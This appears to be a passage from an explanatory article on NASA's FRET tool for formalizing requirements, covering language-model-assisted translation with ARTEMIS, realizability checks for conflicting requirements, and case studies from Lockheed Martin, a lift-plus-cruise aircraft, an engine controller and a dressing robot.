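FRET's formula contains P≥0.9[*collision_detected*], which is about the present timepoint, so the probability can only be 1 or 0. The developers avoided putting the probability field directly before the response because of this same problem, and the timing "immediately" brings it back. The sentence therefore requires detection every time, which is stricter than the 90% the team intended. A timing such as "at the next timepoint" would have allowed a probability between 0 and 1.

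Both formulas correctly translate their sentences. The team had talked with the domain expert for about 10 hours, and both the expert and a FRET specialist had reviewed every sentence. FRET's explanations help a user find such problems only if the user thinks of the right case to try.

### Language models as translators

The slowest step is now the first, when a person rewrites ordinary English as FRETish. Large language models can do this quickly, but they make mistakes, and a wrong formula can look as convincing as a right one. Mavridou and colleagues argue that a model should translate the English into FRETish and FRET should translate the FRETish into logic. An engineer can then read the FRETish sentence and use all of FRET's explanations and checks on it.

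They report that in one of their projects this gave significantly more accurate results than translating straight into LTL, but they give no figures. They do cite a gain of 18–43% from intermediate representations. That number comes from InterTrans, a 2025 study by Macedo and colleagues on translating code between programming languages, so it is only an analogy for requirements.

*Automating Requirements Formalization* (2026) presents ARTEMIS, a system by Daniel Mendoza and Caroline Trippel of Stanford University with Mavridou and Andreas Katis of KBR and NASA Ames. ARTEMIS uses a language model to propose many possible translations, then finds the right one by asking the user about example behaviours.

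The running example is the autopilot pullup requirement. The model splits the English into parts and suggests FRETish fragments for each. For "exceeding sensor limits" it suggests `upon limit` and `whenever limit`, and for "shall latch an autopilot pullup" it suggests nine fragments, including "immediately", "eventually" and "at the next timepoint". The user first confirms that the parts together cover the whole requirement.

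ARTEMIS then takes one part at a time and looks for a short trace that some candidates allow and others forbid. It shows the user the trace and asks whether the system may behave that way. Each answer eliminates the candidates that are inconsistent with it. Since each question is about one part, the trace contains few variables; for the pullup part, the only variable is *pullup*.

An earlier system, LTLTalk, chose traces that separate two candidates at a time, so nine candidates could take eight questions. ARTEMIS looks for a trace that about half of the remaining candidates allow, so that either answer eliminates about half. In the pullup example it needs three questions. The number of questions usually grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but this isn't guaranteed, because an answer may eliminate only one candidate if no two have a trace in common.

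### How well ARTEMIS did

Mendoza and colleagues tested the translation step on 218 real requirements from five datasets, for which experts had written formulas. Four datasets used FRETish, and the fifth, from the electronics company Thales, used PSP, another restricted form of English. For three of the datasets, experts also listed every other reading they considered reasonable, and at least one ventilator requirement had 64. A system succeeded on a requirement if at least one of its ten suggestions was equivalent to a formula that the experts accepted. The table gives ARTEMIS's success rate as a multiple of the best rival method's.

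| Dataset | Requirements | With Gemini 2.5 Flash | With GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung ventilator | 121 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Robots in the nuclear industry | 46 | 1.57 | 1.73 |
| Lockheed Martin | 15 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| DeepSTL (driving, robotics, electronics) | 14 | 1.08 | 1 |
| Thales positioning system | 22 | 1.33 | 2.83 |
| All | 218 | 1.57 | 1.43 |

ARTEMIS had its greatest advantage on requirements with long formulas. On the longer robotics requirements, it succeeded 38% of the time with GPT-4.1, and no rival succeeded on any.

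One of ARTEMIS's rivals gave the language model the full list of LTL templates that FRETish or PSP can express and asked it to choose one. This offered the same range of meanings as ARTEMIS, but in logic instead of English. ARTEMIS was more accurate overall, which suggests that the English-like wording itself helps. However, the test favours ARTEMIS because every requirement in it had an accepted meaning that FRETish or PSP can express. Both language models tested date from 2025, so the gap may be different with the much stronger models now available.

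In a second experiment, Mendoza and colleagues measured how many traces a user would have to judge. ARTEMIS needed at most 11 for any requirement, while LTLTalk needed up to 93. On average, LTLTalk needed 1.74 times as many traces as ARTEMIS, and 2.52 times as many for requirements with more than ten candidates. ARTEMIS took about 19 seconds on average to generate its traces, though the slowest case took 40 minutes.

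In this experiment, a program simulated the user in place of engineers. It answered every question according to an expert's formula, so it never misjudged a trace. A real user could eliminate the correct candidate with one wrong judgement.

The researchers also added the experts' formulas to the candidates, so that there was always a correct one among them. The language model alone often needed many attempts, and for 31 of the 218 requirements it produced no acceptable formula in up to 1,000 suggestions. In real use, even a careful user answering the questions for those requirements would end up with a wrong formula, because ARTEMIS can only choose among the candidates it has.

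## Finding conflicts, and results from NASA and outside projects

Requirements that make sense individually can be impossible to satisfy together. In Lockheed Martin's simplified autopilot, one requirement is to change from TRANSITION to STANDBY when the pilot is in control. Another is to change from TRANSITION to NOMINAL when the system is supported and the sensor data is good. If all three conditions hold during TRANSITION, the autopilot has to enter both states at once.

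Mavridou and colleagues found this conflict in 2020 only because they had a model to test. The model satisfied the first rule but violated the second, and Kind 2's counterexample met the conditions of both. Adding "and the pilot is not in control" to the second rule resolved the conflict. FRET can now find such conflicts without a model by checking whether the requirements are realizable.

### How the check works

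The user first marks each variable as an input or an output. Inputs, such as sensor readings and the pilot's choices, come from the environment, while the system controls the outputs. A requirement set is realizable if some system could satisfy all of it whatever inputs it receives. *Capture, Analyze, Diagnose*, by Katis, Mavridou and colleagues, contrasts this with consistency, which means only that the requirements can all be satisfied together. The two autopilot rules are consistent, because the pilot might never take control during TRANSITION, but they are not realizable, because the autopilot can't prevent the pilot from doing so.

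Conflicts can also involve time. In another pair of rules on Katis and colleagues' slides, one sends the autopilot to STANDBY and keeps it there for five ticks, and the other requires it to reach TRANSITION within the same five ticks. The same inputs can trigger both rules.

FRET starts by splitting the requirements into connected groups. Requirements that constrain the same output go into the same group, and so do requirements linked through a chain of shared outputs. The groups can't conflict with one another, so FRET checks each separately, which is faster.

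It then passes each group to Kind 2 or to JKind, a similar model checker. Both handle integers and real numbers without upper limits, so requirements can refer to speeds and angles. To prove that a group is realizable, they look for a set of "good" states. From a good state, the system has a permitted output that leads to another good state, whatever inputs arrive.

If the group is unrealizable, FRET shows a run that reaches a point where no output satisfies all the requirements. It can also find a minimal conflict, a set of requirements that is unrealizable but becomes realizable if any one of them is removed. The user can replay the conflict in the simulator.

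Katis and colleagues compared FRET with five other tools in 2022. Only FRET split requirements into groups, and only FRET combined unbounded numbers with a diagnosis of conflicts. Unlike two of the other tools, it did not handle liveness requirements, under which something must happen eventually but has no deadline. This is a significant gap because "eventually" is FRETish's default timing. In the four case studies by Farrell and colleagues, 66 of 211 requirements used it, explicitly or by default.

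### A conflict between two rules for a dressing robot

The check found a real conflict in *Plenty to FRET About*. One requirement tells the robot to confirm a command whenever the situation is ambiguous or risky ("|" means "or"):

`whenever ambiguity_present | risk_present Robot shall immediately satisfy confirm_command`

Another tells it to use several modes of communication, such as speech and gesture, before confirming a command that it has heard only in part:

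`whenever speech_commands_incomplete Robot shall before confirm_command satisfy use_multiple_modalities`

The original version of the second sentence includes "with probability > 0.9", but FRET ignores probabilities when it checks realizability. Leaving out the ambiguity for brevity, the formulas are

- G(*risk_present* → *confirm_command*)
- G(*speech_commands_incomplete* → (*use_multiple_modalities* R ¬*confirm_command*))

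The R operator keeps *confirm_command* false through the first timepoint at which the robot uses several modalities, so it must be false at the trigger itself. Suppose a risk arises just as the robot mishears a command:

| Timepoint | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *risk_present* | false | true |
| *speech_commands_incomplete* | false | true |
| *confirm_command* under the first rule | either | must be true |
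| *confirm_command* under the second rule | either | must be false |

No robot can comply at timepoint 1. Using several modalities at or before that moment doesn't help, because the second requirement's count starts at the trigger. A third requirement, about loud background noise, conflicts with the first in the same way.

The missing probability makes no difference here because a robot that confirms at the trigger has no chance of satisfying the second rule. It could matter a great deal in other cases. For example, if a requirement said that a rover's battery must run out with probability below 0.01 and FRET dropped the bound, it would check the requirement that the battery run out.

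The researchers propose changing the first rule to also require several modalities before confirmation. They repeated the check but do not report the result. The three rules can no longer contradict one another, because a robot that never confirms anything satisfies them all. But the first rule no longer requires a confirmation. It also uses "whenever", so it applies again at every timepoint and forbids confirmation for as long as the risk lasts, even after the robot has used several modalities. With "upon", the robot could confirm one timepoint after using them. A realizability check can't detect such mistakes, because a robot can still satisfy the requirements.

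### From requirements to models and running systems

Engineers can export their requirements from FRET to tools that check a design or a running system. For Simulink models, the main tool is CoCoSim, an open-source NASA program. After the user links the names in a requirement to signals, CoCoSim adds a block to the model that monitors the requirement, then runs a model checker such as Kind 2. For running systems, the program Ogma passes the requirements to Copilot, which generates a runtime monitor in C with predictable time and memory use. FRET also connects to R2U2, another runtime monitor. Aurandt, Johannsen and colleagues, including Katis and Mavridou, described this connection in a 2026 paper on systems with limited resources.

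### The ten Lockheed Martin problems

The largest early test of FRET with CoCoSim covered all ten of Lockheed Martin's problems, which come with Simulink models and 74 requirements in English. Mavridou and colleagues divided the work among a control engineer, a requirements expert and a verification expert. They gave Kind 2 up to two hours for its analysis.

| Problem | Requirements | In FRETish | Analysed | Satisfied | Violated | Undecided |
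|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant signal monitor | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Simplified autopilot | 13 | 13 | 13 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Signal integrator | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Control regulators | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Guidance algorithm | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Neural network | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Control surface allocator | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Full aeroplane with autopilot | 14 | 13 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
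| Airspeed monitor | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rotation matrix | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 74 | 69 | 64 | 23 | 23 | 18 |

Writing the requirements in FRETish was the easier part. The team left out five requirements, but only one of them could not be expressed in the language, because its condition had to persist for ten seconds. Of the other four, two were unclear even to the control engineer, one was trivial, and one had no counterpart in the model.

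Analysis was harder, especially for large models. Kind 2 checked each of the eight requirements for the aeroplane's roll autopilot in under a second. It couldn't analyse the five requirements for the whole aeroplane, because that model contains a loop of signals that depend on one another at the same timepoint.

One violated requirement applies when the pilot switches on roll hold mode while the aircraft is banked by more than 30 degrees. The autopilot should then aim for a bank of 30 degrees in the same direction. The team needed three attempts to write this in FRETish because the rule applies only at the moment the mode begins. In Kind 2's counterexample, the aircraft was banked at −90 degrees, but the autopilot aimed for 0 instead of −30. The model was using the roll angle from one timepoint earlier. Mavridou and colleagues believe the model is incomplete or wrong.

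Some of the 23 violations came from conflicting or ambiguous requirements rather than errors in the models, and others may come from the analysis. Kind 2 can't calculate sines and cosines, so the team gave it only the range of their values. In the rotation problem, this produced impossible counterexamples in which the cosine of zero was zero. The rotation problem accounts for six of the violations, and the paper doesn't separate the genuine ones from the spurious ones.

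### The Lift-Plus-Cruise aircraft

*Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*, by Pressburger, Katis and colleagues, describes using FRET to write requirements from scratch, whereas the Lockheed Martin study used existing requirements and models. The lift-plus-cruise design is a NASA concept for an electric aircraft that takes off vertically on rotors and then flies on its wings, pushed by a rear propeller. Over eight months of part-time work, the researchers met regularly with the control engineers and turned the engineers' diagrams into 53 requirements.

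They concentrated on landing, when the aircraft passes through four modes, from flying on its wings to hovering on its rotors. Their first version was realizable but wrong, because it specified when the aircraft must change mode but not when it must stay in one. In one permitted run, the aircraft went straight from wing-borne flight to hovering mode at about 120 knots. The team added rules that keep the aircraft in its current mode until a condition for leaving it is met. The developers also added a feature to FRET that displays such permitted runs.

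The researchers then required the aircraft to reach hovering mode within 10 ticks. The aircraft starts at 120 knots, can slow by at most 10 knots per tick, and must be at 20 knots or less to enter hovering mode. Slowing down takes 10 ticks and changing mode takes one more, so the requirements were unrealizable with a limit of 10 ticks but realizable with 11.

The researchers expected winds of up to 30 knots to make the landing impossible, since ground speed would depend on the wind. But FRET reported that the requirements were realizable because the aircraft could fly backwards to compensate, as the example run showed. After the researchers ruled out negative airspeeds, the requirements became unrealizable, even with 16 ticks. With winds of at most 20 knots, they were realizable within 13 ticks.

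The check also depends on how users classify variables. The researchers first made hover control an input, but the requirements were then unrealizable because the pilot might never select it, so they made it an output. They also found that a minimal conflict can leave out necessary requirements, such as the one limiting the aircraft to its four modes, and that users still had to work out for themselves what had gone wrong.

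Finally, the team generated runtime monitors for three requirements and ran them in a flight simulator. One monitor checked whether the wind stayed within 30 knots. If the wind exceeded that limit, the monitor kept reporting a violation even after the wind dropped, because it checked whether the requirement had held at every timepoint so far. The team added a reset button as a workaround.

### Use on NASA missions

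Pressburger and colleagues call the Lift-Plus-Cruise work a research project. There is much less on record about FRET's use on actual missions. In 2020, Giannakopoulou and colleagues wrote that they were helping a mission at NASA Ames use FRET. The mission's developers struggled at first with the finer points of FRETish but improved quickly because their requirements followed a few recurring patterns. Mavridou and colleagues wrote the same year that space projects at Ames were starting to use FRET with CoCoSim.

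Neither paper names a mission or reports the number of requirements written, the errors found or whether the work affected flight software. They also don't discuss whether NASA's software rules or handbook recommend FRET. The papers are good evidence that NASA researchers use the tool and that at least one mission tried it, but not that it is part of normal practice.

### Results from outside teams

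Farrell and colleagues believed theirs was the first published report on an industrial use of FRET by a team that had not helped develop it. They worked on the aircraft engine controller with an aerospace company in Ireland, now part of Collins Aerospace, and met its engineers for an hour each month over 10 months. The company supplied 14 requirements in English and 20 outline test cases. The team translated the 14 requirements directly, then added 28 that were more detailed, for a total of 42.

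Much of the new detail came from the conversations rather than the documents. "Sensor faults", for example, meant that a reading was missing or too far from its normal value. The company's engineers found the FRETish versions "much more clear" than the English and said FRET was useful because "it forces you to think about the actual meaning". They also called FRET very easy to use, but they already knew other formal tools, so newcomers might find it harder. When exporting the requirements, the team had difficulty generating the checks and attaching them to the Simulink model because the model was so large.

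For the lung ventilator, the team started from a specification written for a 2024 conference and expressed 121 of 142 requirements in FRETish. They used these to build a model in Event-B, a method in which engineers add detail in stages and prove each stage correct. FRET can't export to Event-B, so they translated the requirements by hand and left more than 60 for later. They also built monitors by hand from 20 FRETish requirements in another project, on a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages. Running the monitors in simulation and on a physical test bed exposed errors in the requirements.

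The dressing robot is the most recent of these cases. Over 10 weeks, two researchers turned 146 English requirements from a hazard analysis into 117 distinct FRETish ones. The number fell because requirements written for different hazards often specified the same behaviour, though the researchers had to split some of the English ones. The team spent about 10 hours with the domain expert settling what vague words meant. "Timely", for instance, became 5 ticks in one requirement and 30 seconds in another.

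In the realizability check, Kind 2 crashed on one group of safety requirements, ran out of time on two groups and found four unrealizable at the first timepoint. Three other categories had similar problems, and the researchers concluded that they had not specified enough about the robot's starting state. They checked each category separately, so they could not have found a conflict between, say, a safety requirement and a communication requirement.

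These teams are less independent of FRET's developers than they once were. Mavridou helped Farrell and colleagues with FRET during the engine project, and Farrell later worked on the probabilistic extension. Farrell also co-wrote the dressing study and, with Mavridou, Katis and Mari Aoki, a 2026 FRET tutorial.

Both the engine and dressing projects had repetitive requirements. In the engine requirements, the same long definition of a sensor fault appears many times, and each correction meant editing every copy by hand. Members of the engine team responded with Mu-FRET, an extension that restructures requirements without changing their meaning. For example, it can move a repeated expression into one place so that other requirements can refer to it. According to VALU3S's *mu fret* page, the work goes back to a 2022 paper on refactoring, and Luckcuck, Sheridan and colleagues published a full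 catalogue of such changes in 2026. The dressing team repeated a two-stage recovery procedure in five requirements and thought Mu-FRET would have helped, but they have not yet tried it.
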